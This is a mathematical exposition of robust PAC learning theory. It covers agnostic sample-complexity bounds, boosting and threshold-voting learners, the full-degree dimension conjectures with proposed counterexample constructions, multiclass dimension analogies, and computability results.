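3. Output the majority vote.

For example, suppose the hypotheses are thresholds, the adversary moves points by up to 0.1, and the sample is (0.1, −1), (0.2, −1), (0.7, +1), (0.8, −1), (0.9, +1). No threshold is robustly correct on all five examples, but any threshold in the interval (0.3, 0.6] errs only on (0.8, −1). The learner discards that example and boosts on the other four. The vote makes at most one robust error on the original sample, which is the fewest any threshold can make.

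The vote can err only on the discarded examples, so it makes no more robust errors on the sample than the best hypothesis in H. It remains to show that the vote does about as well on new data. The guarantee for realizable learners does not imply this, because RERM uses the whole sample to choose which examples to keep, so the subsample is not a set of independent draws.

Compression avoids this problem. As in the realizable setting, an ordered list of k training examples determines the vote, with k of order 𝔇 log m. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the predictor from each of the m^k possible lists, and adding up the failure probabilities covers all the lists at once, however the learner made its selection. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the robust risk of the vote exceeds its error rate on the sample by at most

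√[(k ln m + ln(2/δ)) / (2(m − k))].

Similarly, the best hypothesis in H has an error rate on the sample of at most R* + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), again with probability at least 1 − δ/2. Combining the two bounds and solving for m gives a sample complexity of at most order

(𝔇/ε²) · log²(𝔇/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε².

The factor 1/ε² replaces the 1/ε of the realizable case because even the best hypothesis makes errors, so the learner can't reject a predictor for a single mistake. It has to compare error rates, which vary by about 1/√m between samples of size m.

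For thresholds with 𝔇 = 3 and a million training examples, the compression bound guarantees with 95% probability that the robust risk is at most about 12 percentage points above R*. The corresponding guarantee in the realizable case was a robust risk of at most 2.8%.

A finite 𝔇_U(H) is therefore sufficient for agnostic robust learning. It is also necessary, because an agnostic learner must also succeed on every robustly realizable distribution. Thus, in both the realizable and agnostic settings, H is robustly learnable if and only if 𝔇_U(H) is finite.

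### Is the bound tight for a fixed pair?

Montasser and colleagues state that 𝔇 characterizes the agnostic sample complexity tightly, up to logarithmic factors, reasoning that agnostic learning needs at least as many examples as realizable learning. But this gives a lower bound of order 𝔇/ε, while the upper bound is of order 𝔇/ε², apart from logarithms. The bounds match in their dependence on 𝔇 but differ by a factor of 1/ε. For 𝔇 = 10 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, they are 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

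The earlier lower bound in terms of the robust shattering dimension, of order dim_U(H)/ε², does have the full factor 1/ε². To prove it, take k robustly shattered points z_1, …, z_k, with the instances x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ from which the adversary can reach each z_i, and give each point its own coin problem:

- For each i, a fair coin flip decides which of (x_i⁺, +1) and (x_i⁻, −1) is the more common example.
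- The distribution picks one of the k pairs uniformly at random. It then draws the more common example of that pair with probability 1/2 + γ and the other with probability 1/2 − γ.

By robust shattering, some hypothesis in H is robustly correct on the more common example of every pair, so R* is at most 1/2 − γ. If a learner gives z_i the label of the less common example, it errs on the more common one, which adds 2γ to its robust risk on that pair.

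The pairs give no information about each other, and each pair receives about n/k of the n training examples. A standard calculation shows that, if n is at most k/(16γ²), the learner gets each z_i wrong with probability at least 1/4. Its expected robust risk then exceeds R* by at least 2γ · 1/4 = γ/2, which is 2ε when γ = 4ε. The learner therefore needs at least on the order of k/ε² examples, and k can be as large as dim_U(H).

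For example, suppose that in the first pair of touching intervals, (0, +1) occurs 60% of the time and (2, −1) occurs 40% of the time. The best label for the meeting point 1 is +1, but the learner can learn this only by seeing enough examples from that pair. With k pairs, it must see enough examples from each one.

The two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors when dim_U(H) is close to 𝔇. For example, halfspaces with d protected features have dim_U(H) = d and 𝔇 at most 3d, so agnostic learning at a fixed confidence level takes on the order of d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The factor of 1/ε remains unexplained only for pairs where 𝔇 is much larger than dim_U(H), if any exist.

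### Two dimensions in multiclass learning

Learning with more than two labels raises a similar question, and the answer involves two dimensions. The Natarajan dimension is the largest k for which some k points have two labellings, differing at every point, such that the hypotheses produce every labelling that takes each point's label from one of the two. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension has a weaker requirement. It is the largest k for which the hypotheses produce, on some k points, a finite set of labellings such that, for each labelling in the set and each point, another labelling in the set differs from it only at that point. Both dimensions equal the VC dimension when there are only two labels.

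Brukhim and colleagues proved in 2022 that a class is learnable in the multiclass setting exactly when its DS dimension is finite, and that the Natarajan dimension can be 1 for a class that is not learnable. It was therefore natural to expect an agnostic sample complexity of order DS/ε². But Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, proved that it is of order

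(Nat + log(1/δ))/ε² + d_real/ε,

up to logarithms. Here Nat is the Natarajan dimension, and d_real is the number of examples needed to bring the risk below a fixed constant under 1/2 in the realizable setting. They could only place d_real between orders DS and DS^1.5, up to logarithms. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (2026) closes this gap and replaces d_real with DS, again up to logarithms.

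For a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and DS dimension 100, the new expression gives about 20,000 examples at ε = 0.01, while the expected DS/ε² would give a million. Both figures ignore logarithms, constants and the confidence term.

Cohen and colleagues' learner works in two stages. It first uses about d_real/ε examples to find a short list of candidate labels for each instance. The list almost always contains the best hypothesis's prediction when that prediction is correct. The learner then uses about Nat/ε² examples, where Nat is the Natarajan dimension, to choose among the listed labels. The Natarajan dimension is enough to bound the number of examples in this stage because few labels remain.

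Montasser and colleagues had already compared robust shattering to Natarajan shattering in 2022, because both correspond to cubes in a one-inclusion graph. By analogy, the agnostic robust sample complexity might be of order dim_U(H)/ε² + 𝔇/ε, which would match the two lower bounds above, but this has not been proved. The multiclass proof needs fewer examples because it shortens a long list of labels. A robust learner starts with only two labels, so a robust version of the first stage would need a different idea.

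### Agnostic bounds for every adversary

In the uniform question, the VC dimension d takes the place of 𝔇. Montasser applies the 2019 reduction with bagging as the realizable learner. Bagging on a number of examples of order d reaches robust risk 1/3, and boosting combines the bagged votes into a majority of majorities. With n training examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is at most R* plus a constant times

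√[(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n].

The squared logarithm again comes from boosting and compression. The learner makes on the order of d* · (log n + log(1/δ)) RERM calls.

Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid the reduction and remove the logarithms. They analyse binomial bagging directly in the agnostic setting and prove that, with m training examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is at most R* plus a constant times

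√[R* · (d + log(1/δ)) / m] + (d + log(1/δ)) / m.

Since R* is at most 1, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for every distribution and every perturbation map. Ordinary agnostic learning also needs this many, so in the worst case robustness again increases the number of examples by at most a constant factor.

This is called a first-order bound because it depends on the best achievable risk, R*. When R* = 0, the square-root term vanishes and the realizable rate remains. In general, the number of examples needed is of order (d + log(1/δ)) · (R*/ε² + 1/ε). If R* ≤ ε, agnostic learning therefore takes about as many examples as realizable learning.

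### Why a majority vote is too crude

In the realizable setting, the majority vote over subsets works because each hypothesis can make robust errors only on examples outside the subset it was trained on. When no hypothesis fits the data, RERM can also err on examples it was trained on, and the majority vote can do much worse than the individual hypotheses.

Suppose there are three equally likely instances, all labeled +1, and the adversary cannot change them. H consists of h_1, h_2 and h_3, where h_i assigns +1 to the i-th instance and −1 to the other two, so each hypothesis has risk 2/3. RERM picks the hypothesis whose instance occurs most often in the subset, and picks the lowest-numbered one in a tie. The sample has 12 examples, four of each instance.

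| Instance | Share of voters that assign +1 | Share of voters that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 3 | 21% | 79% |

On every instance, more than half of the hypotheses in the vote are wrong, so the majority vote has risk 1. A larger sample does not remove the problem, because the counts of the three instances vary between samples about as much as they vary between subsets. At any sample size, there is therefore a substantial chance that no hypothesis is best on half of the subsets.

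The vote shares still contain useful information. Averaged over the three instances, 2/3 of the voters are wrong, which equals the risk of each hypothesis. The majority vote makes more errors because its cutoff at one half produces a complete error even when only 52% of the voters are wrong. A learner that predicted +1 wherever at least 20% of the voters do would make no errors.

If we choose a threshold u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and predict +1 at z when at least a share u of the voters do, the probability of a robust error on a given example equals the share of voters that are wrong at the worst perturbation. The expected robust risk over thresholds is therefore the average of these shares over examples, so at least one threshold has robust risk no greater than that average.

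### Learning the threshold

Hanneke and Shaeiri choose the threshold using examples that played no part in the voting. For simplicity, let m be divisible by 3:

1. For each t from m/3 to 2m/3 − 1, run RERM on every subset of the first t training examples, and compute the share of the resulting hypotheses that assign +1 to each z.
2. Average these shares over all t. Call the result the score of z.
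3. On the last third of the sample, find the threshold u for which predicting +1 at scores of at least u makes the fewest robust errors. If several thresholds tie, take the largest.
4. Output the predictor with this threshold.

Step 3 reduces to learning a threshold on the line, even when H is complicated and the perturbation sets are infinite. For an example with label −1, only the highest score in U(x) matters, because the predictor makes a robust error exactly when that score reaches u. For an example with label +1, only the lowest score matters. Each held-out example can therefore be replaced by a single number with its label. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so the number of held-out examples needed does not depend on d.

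### The truncated loss

The remaining task is to show that the average share of wrong voters is not much larger than R* on new data. Take any n examples, and let p_i be the largest share of voters, trained without example i, that are wrong at a single point of U(x_i). Call this point z_i. The proof compares the errors at these points on the examples that a random subset keeps and on those it omits:

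- On the kept examples, RERM makes no more robust errors than the hypothesis that is best on the full sample. If that hypothesis makes r robust errors on the n examples, this is at most r/2 on average.
- On the omitted examples, the expected number of errors at the points z_i is half the sum of the p_i, since each example has a chance of 1/2 of being omitted.
- The difference between the two counts depends on how closely the errors of a hypothesis can follow n coin flips. For a class of VC dimension d, the expected difference is at most of order √(dn).

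The sum of the p_i is therefore at most r plus a constant times √(dn). The second term divided by n is of order √(d/n), which is the right rate in the worst case, but this term does not shrink when the best hypothesis makes few errors. For example, on a robustly realizable sample of a million examples with d = 10, √(dn) is about 3,200, but the majority vote makes at most 60d = 600 leave-one-out errors, however large the sample is.

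The truncated loss removes this excess. It subtracts a small number α from each p_i and replaces negative results with zero. If α = 0.1, an example on which 8% of the voters are wrong contributes nothing, and one on which 30% are wrong contributes 0.2. Let N be the number of examples with p_i above α. Only these contribute, so the sum of the truncated losses is at most

r + C√(dN) − αN,

where C is a constant. If N is small, the square root is small, and if N is large, the subtracted term outweighs it. The expression never exceeds r + C²d/(4α), which doesn't grow with the sample size.

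Ignoring small shares does little harm to the choice of threshold. We average over thresholds from α to 1 − α instead of from 0 to 1. If α = 0.1, an example with p_i = 0.3 and label −1 causes an error only for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3, and the length of this interval is exactly the truncated loss. The narrower range increases the bound by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 2α).

The full proof also uses the average over prefixes to obtain a high-probability guarantee, as in the realizable setting. The resulting robust risk is at most

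(1 + 10α) · R* + C′ · (d + log(1/δ)) / (αm),

with another constant C′. A smaller α brings the first term closer to R* but increases the second. The choice that balances them gives the first-order bound. Since α appears only in the proof, the learner does not need to know R*, d or the best value of α.

### How much the logarithms matter

The table gives the number of examples at which each bound on the excess robust risk falls to ε. All constants are 1, logarithms are natural, d = 10 and δ = 0.05.

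| Bound | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser | 141,000 | 29.6 million |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, any R* | 1,300 | 130,000 |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, R* = 0.1 | 340 | 15,500 |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, R* = 0.01 | 180 | 3,400 |

The first row also applies to the 2022 bound for a fixed pair with 𝔇 = 10, because that bound has the same form. At ε = 0.01, the squared logarithm alone multiplies the bound by more than 200. The true constants are unknown or large, so the figures are useful for comparing the bounds but not for estimating how much data a learner needs in practice.

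The agnostic theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri is harder to check than their realizable one. Its choice of threshold relies on a lemma from another 2026 preprint, by Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy. Without this lemma, classical bounds for thresholds on the line would still give the same result, only with d + log m in place of d. Hanneke and Shaeiri also disclose that their main technical ideas came from an iterative process involving two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

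Their learner also requires a lot of computation as stated, because it calls RERM on every subset of every prefix. They show how to replace the full vote with a small random sample of voters, but only in the realizable setting. Montasser's agnostic learner needs more examples but has an explicit bound on the number of RERM calls.

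## The search for a simpler dimension

The definition of 𝔇_U(H) refers to every orientation of a subgraph. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues proposed the full-degree dimension as a simpler equivalent. It depends only on which examples have edges.

### The full-degree dimension

The full-degree dimension is the largest n for which the global one-inclusion graph on datasets of size n has a nonempty finite subgraph with this property:

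every example in every dataset has at least one edge.

If the property holds for arbitrarily large n, the dimension is infinite.

The property is easy to check on a given subgraph. The cube built from four robustly shattered points has 16 datasets, so we need to find an edge for each of 64 examples instead of checking four billion orientations. Every cube built this way from robustly shattered points has the property, so the full-degree dimension is at least the robust shattering dimension dim_U(H).

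For thresholds with an adversary that moves points by up to 0.1, the full-degree dimension is 1. Suppose a subgraph had the property for some n ≥ 2. Every edge replaces an example with one of the opposite label, so we could follow edges from any dataset until all labels were +1. Let b be the largest instance in the resulting dataset, and let a be another. An edge at b leads to a negative instance c within 0.2 of b. But a threshold can be robustly correct on both (c, −1) and (a, +1) only if c is more than 0.2 below a, and therefore more than 0.2 below b. So there is no edge at b, which contradicts the assumption.

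When U(x) = {x}, the full-degree dimension equals the VC dimension. An edge then keeps all the instances and flips one label. In a subgraph with the full-degree property, we can flip any label at each step, so we can reach all 2^n labellings of the same n points. The points are distinct because a repeated example has no edges, so H shatters them. Conversely, the labellings of n shattered points form a cube, which has the property. 𝔇_U(H), by contrast, can be up to three times the VC dimension in this case.

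Montasser and colleagues conjectured that the number of examples needed for robust learning in the realizable setting is proportional to the full-degree dimension, with constants that depend only on ε and δ. In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed it as a problem for future work.

### Cubes and pseudo-cubes

The conjecture is inspired by learning with more than two labels, where the DS dimension characterizes learnability and the Natarajan dimension does not. The DS dimension replaces the cubes in the Natarajan dimension's definition with what Brukhim and colleagues call pseudo-cubes, which are finite sets of labellings in which every labelling has a neighbour at each point.

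With two labels, every pseudo-cube is a cube, by the same flipping argument as above. With three labels A, B and C, six labellings of two points form a pseudo-cube that is not a cube:

```
AA --- BA --- BB
|              |
AC --- CC --- CB
```

The two letters are the labels of the first and second points, and each line joins two labellings that differ at one point. A cube would need two first letters that both occur with the same two second letters. But A occurs with A and C, B with A and B, and C with B and C, so no two first letters share both second letters. The Natarajan dimension of this set is 1, and its DS dimension is 2.

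Pseudo-cubes without larger cubes are harder to find in higher dimensions. Brukhim and colleagues draw a three-dimensional one with 54 labellings, which correspond to the triangles tiling a hexagon whose opposite sides are glued together. For arbitrary dimensions, they use a geometric construction by Januszkiewicz and Świątkowski. It gives their unlearnable class, which has Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension. Such a class needs infinitely many labels, because the Natarajan dimension characterizes learnability when the number of labels is bounded.

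The word "finite" in the definition of a pseudo-cube is essential. Brukhim and colleagues describe an infinite class in which every function has a neighbour at every point, yet the class has DS dimension 1 and is learnable.

The robust problem has only two labels, but each example also includes an instance, and infinitely many instances may share a perturbation. The instances can therefore serve as extra labels. A finite subgraph in which every example has an edge is the robust counterpart of a pseudo-cube.

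### Where the multiclass proof breaks down

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2014 that a finite DS dimension is necessary for multiclass learning. Suppose a class contains a pseudo-cube on n points, and a learner sees the labels of all but one point. The labellings in the pseudo-cube that agree on those n − 1 points form a group of m ≥ 2 members, each with a different label at the hidden point. The learner can predict only one of these labels, so it errs on the other m − 1 members, at least half of the group. Each labelling belongs to n groups, one for each choice of hidden point, so the average out-degree, which is the average number of groups in which the learner errs on a labelling, is at least n/2.

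This step does not carry over to robust learning. The explanation and the two constructions below are not from the papers cited here, and no referee has checked them.

Suppose the training data and the input z allow one positive completion and nine negative ones. The edges labelled z form a star centred on the positive completion. A learner that assigns −1 to z errs on one of the ten completions. If the ten completions had different labels, a multiclass learner would err on nine. If most groups look like this star, every example can have an edge while the average out-degree is only about n/10.

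Stars show only that the proof has a gap. Refuting the conjecture requires a class that is easy to learn but has a large full-degree dimension.

### A class with full degree that is easy to learn

Suppose there are n numbered slots. An instance is a slot number with a tag attached, and each tag has a fixed label. The adversary can remove the tag, leaving only the slot number, written z_i for slot i. A tagged instance x in slot i therefore has U(x) = {x, z_i}.

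We then choose a finite list of allowed datasets, each with one tagged instance per slot. For every allowed dataset v, H contains one hypothesis h_v:

- On the instances in v, it gives the correct labels.
- On each bare slot, it gives the label of the instance that v has in that slot.
- On every other tagged instance, it gives the opposite of the label it gives to the bare slot.

So h_v is robustly correct on the examples in v and on no other tagged instance. We let the adversary turn a bare slot into any point, so bare slots never occur as unaltered instances in realizable data. The learner can read the label of a tagged instance from its tag. The learner's only difficulty is labeling the bare slots it has not seen in training.

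In the counterexample, a tag consists of a label, a badge and a record that lists one label for each of the other slots. Of any two different badges, exactly one beats the other, and for any n − 1 badges, some other badge beats them all. For n = 2, rock, paper and scissors meet these conditions. For n = 3, we can number seven badges from 0 to 6 and let a beat b if a − b leaves a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. For larger n, Paul Erdős showed in 1963 that with enough badges, deciding each contest by a coin flip has a positive probability of meeting the conditions.

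A dataset is allowed if it meets two conditions:

- Its badges are all different and can be ranked so that each beats all those below it.
- Each record is correct about every slot whose badge ranks lower.

Every example in every allowed dataset has an edge. We can find an edge for slot i by replacing its instance with an instance that has the opposite label, a badge that beats the other n − 1, and a record of the other n − 1 labels. Because the new badge beats the others, the records in the other slots no longer need to be correct about slot i, so the new dataset is allowed. The edge between the two datasets carries the label z_i. Since there are finitely many allowed datasets, the full-degree dimension is at least n.

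But this class is easy to learn. The learner finds the highest-ranking badge in its training sample and uses the record next to it to label the slots it has not seen. It can make a robust error only on a test example whose badge outranks every badge in the sample. As with thresholds, the probability that such examples make up more than a fraction ε of the distribution is at most (1 − ε)^m after m training examples. So ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough for every n, which is 60 examples when ε = δ = 0.05.

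If the construction is right, the conjecture is false as stated. We can also combine the classes for all n into one class, with each hypothesis erring on the instances that belong to any other n. The combined class is learnable but has infinite full-degree dimension, so finite full-degree dimension is not necessary for robust learning. 𝔇_U(H) is at most 3 here, because the learner's orientation never has out-degree above 1.

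The badges resemble timestamps, in that each record is correct about everything older. With ordinary timestamps, the list of allowed datasets would be infinite, because a later timestamp must always be available. The badges instead beat each other in cycles, which keeps the list finite, so the finiteness condition does not exclude this class.

The construction leaves open whether finite full-degree dimension is sufficient, and a direct argument gives only a weak bound. If the dimension is k, then every finite subgraph on datasets of size k + 1 contains a dataset with an example that has no edge. We can direct all of that dataset's edges outwards, delete the dataset and repeat, which keeps every out-degree at most k. The resulting learner has expected robust risk at most k/(k + 1). For k ≥ 2, this bound is worse than random guessing between two labels, so it does not guarantee the weak learner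 that boosting needs.

### Can robust shattering stay bounded?

Montasser and colleagues' second conjecture is that finite dim_U(H) is not sufficient for robust learning. Specifically, they conjecture that dim_U(H) can stay bounded while 𝔇_U(H) grows without limit. They base this on the same multiclass analogy.

We can use the slots to turn a multiclass example into a robust one. Let the tags be the labels of a multiclass problem, and let the allowed datasets be the labellings in a pseudo-cube with Natarajan dimension 1. To robustly shatter k bare slots, H would need two tags in each slot and all 2^k combinations of them. These combinations would form a k-dimensional cube, which Natarajan dimension 1 rules out for k > 1, so dim_U(H) is at most 1.

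It remains to give each tag a label of +1 or −1. An edge requires opposite labels, so a bad choice could remove too many edges. The ring of six above does not work, because A, B and C would all need to have pairwise opposite labels in the first slot. A ring of eight does:

```
AA --- BA --- BB --- CB
|                     |
AD --- DD --- DC --- CC
```

If A and C have the label +1 and B and D have the label −1, every line joins two datasets whose differing tags have opposite labels, so every example has an edge. No two first letters both occur with the same two second letters, so dim_U(H) is 1, although the full-degree dimension is 2. If we keep only the labels, the ring goes twice around the square (+, +), (−, +), (−, −), (+, −).

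For larger pseudo-cubes, we can choose the label of each tag by a coin flip. Take a group of m ≥ 2 datasets that differ only in slot i. Any two members with opposite labels in that slot are joined by an edge directed out of one of them. The members with no outgoing edge in slot i must therefore all have the same label there. So the number of members with an outgoing edge in that slot is at least the number with the less common label, which averages at least m/4 over the coin flips. For m = 2, for example, the labels differ with probability 1/2, and one of the two members then has an outgoing edge.

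Each dataset belongs to n groups, so some choice of labels makes the average out-degree at least n/4 under every orientation. The conversion from learners to orientations then implies that every learner with n/2 examples has expected robust risk at least 1/16 on some robustly realizable distribution. The pseudo-cubes of Brukhim and colleagues exist for every n, so the number of examples needed grows without limit. 𝔇_U(H) must grow with it, while dim_U(H) stays at 1. If this argument holds, it proves the second conjecture.

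### Why partial concept classes do not give the answer

Another possible shortcut is to treat robust learning as learning partial concept classes, whose functions may be undefined at some points. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) restates a 2021 result by Alon and colleagues that the VC dimension still characterizes learnability for such classes. A distribution is robustly realizable exactly when it is realizable for the partial functions that Attias and colleagues used in semi-supervised learning.

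Montasser and colleagues point out that this captures the assumption about the data but not the goal of robust learning, because the guarantee for partial classes does not cover perturbed inputs.

For the touching intervals, the partial class has VC dimension 0, yet no learner can learn the original class robustly.

### Learners that a computer can run

Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) prove in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* that robust shattering does not characterize a related kind of learning, in which the learner must be an algorithm and its predictors must be programs that always halt. They put no limit on running time, and the instances are natural numbers.

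Their computable robust shattering dimension is the smallest k for which a program can demonstrate that H does not robustly shatter k + 1 points. Given k + 1 pairs of instances whose perturbation sets would permit robust shattering by some class of functions, the program must return a labelling that no hypothesis in H achieves robustly.

If a program can list all pairs (x, z) with z in U(x), then finite computable dimension is necessary for computable robust learning. Gourdeau and colleagues also prove that it is not sufficient, using a class whose perturbation sets encode an undecidable problem. Every hypothesis assigns +1 to all odd numbers. On the even numbers, it assigns +1 up to some threshold and −1 beyond it. For each logical formula, numbered i, there is a distribution on three instances:

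| Instance | Label | Probability | What the adversary can change it into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6i | +1 | 1/2 | Any odd number |
| 6i + 2 | +1 | 1/6 | Nothing else |
| 6i + 4 | −1 | 1/3 | 6i + 2, and 2j + 1 whenever proof number j proves formula i |

A program can check whether a given proof proves a given formula, so it can also decide whether z belongs to U(x). But the best label for 6i + 2 depends on whether any proof exists:

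- If there is no proof, −1 is best. It causes an error on 6i + 2, with probability 1/6, while +1 would cause an error on 6i + 4, with probability 1/3.
- If there is a proof, the adversary can turn 6i and 6i + 4 into the same odd number. The best predictor gives up on 6i + 4, for a robust risk of 1/3. Assigning −1 to 6i + 2 would add another 1/6.

An agnostic learner with ε below 1/6 would therefore have to determine whether the formula has a proof, which no algorithm can do for all formulas.

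This result does not settle the second conjecture of Montasser and colleagues. The class has VC dimension 1, so it is robustly learnable without the computability requirement, and 𝔇_U(H) is finite. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest only that their result might offer insight into the original question.

They also show that RERM can be impossible to compute. In one of their examples, a program can determine whether any hypothesis makes a robust error on any example, yet no program can carry out RERM on every sample. A program can try hypotheses in turn until it finds one without robust errors, but if none exists, the search never ends. This matters for the agnostic reduction from 2019, which starts by running RERM on a sample that may not be robustly realizable.

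### Real-valued predictions

When predictors output real numbers instead of two labels, the usual counterpart of the VC dimension is the fat-shattering dimension. At scale γ, it is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. The class shatters a set if each point can be given a reference value so that, for every way of marking the points "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least γ above the reference value at every point marked "above" and at least γ below it at every point marked "below". Idan Attias and Steve Hanneke proved in 2023 that if a class has finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale, it is robustly learnable for every perturbation map, in both the realizable and the agnostic setting.

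As with the VC dimension, this condition is not necessary for a fixed adversary. Let the class contain all functions from an infinite set X to the interval [0, 1], and let U(x) = X. The fat-shattering dimension is infinite at small scales. But if a function's values range from a to b, the constant (a + b)/2 is never further from the correct value than the function's worst output is. The learner therefore needs to consider only constants, which are easy to estimate.
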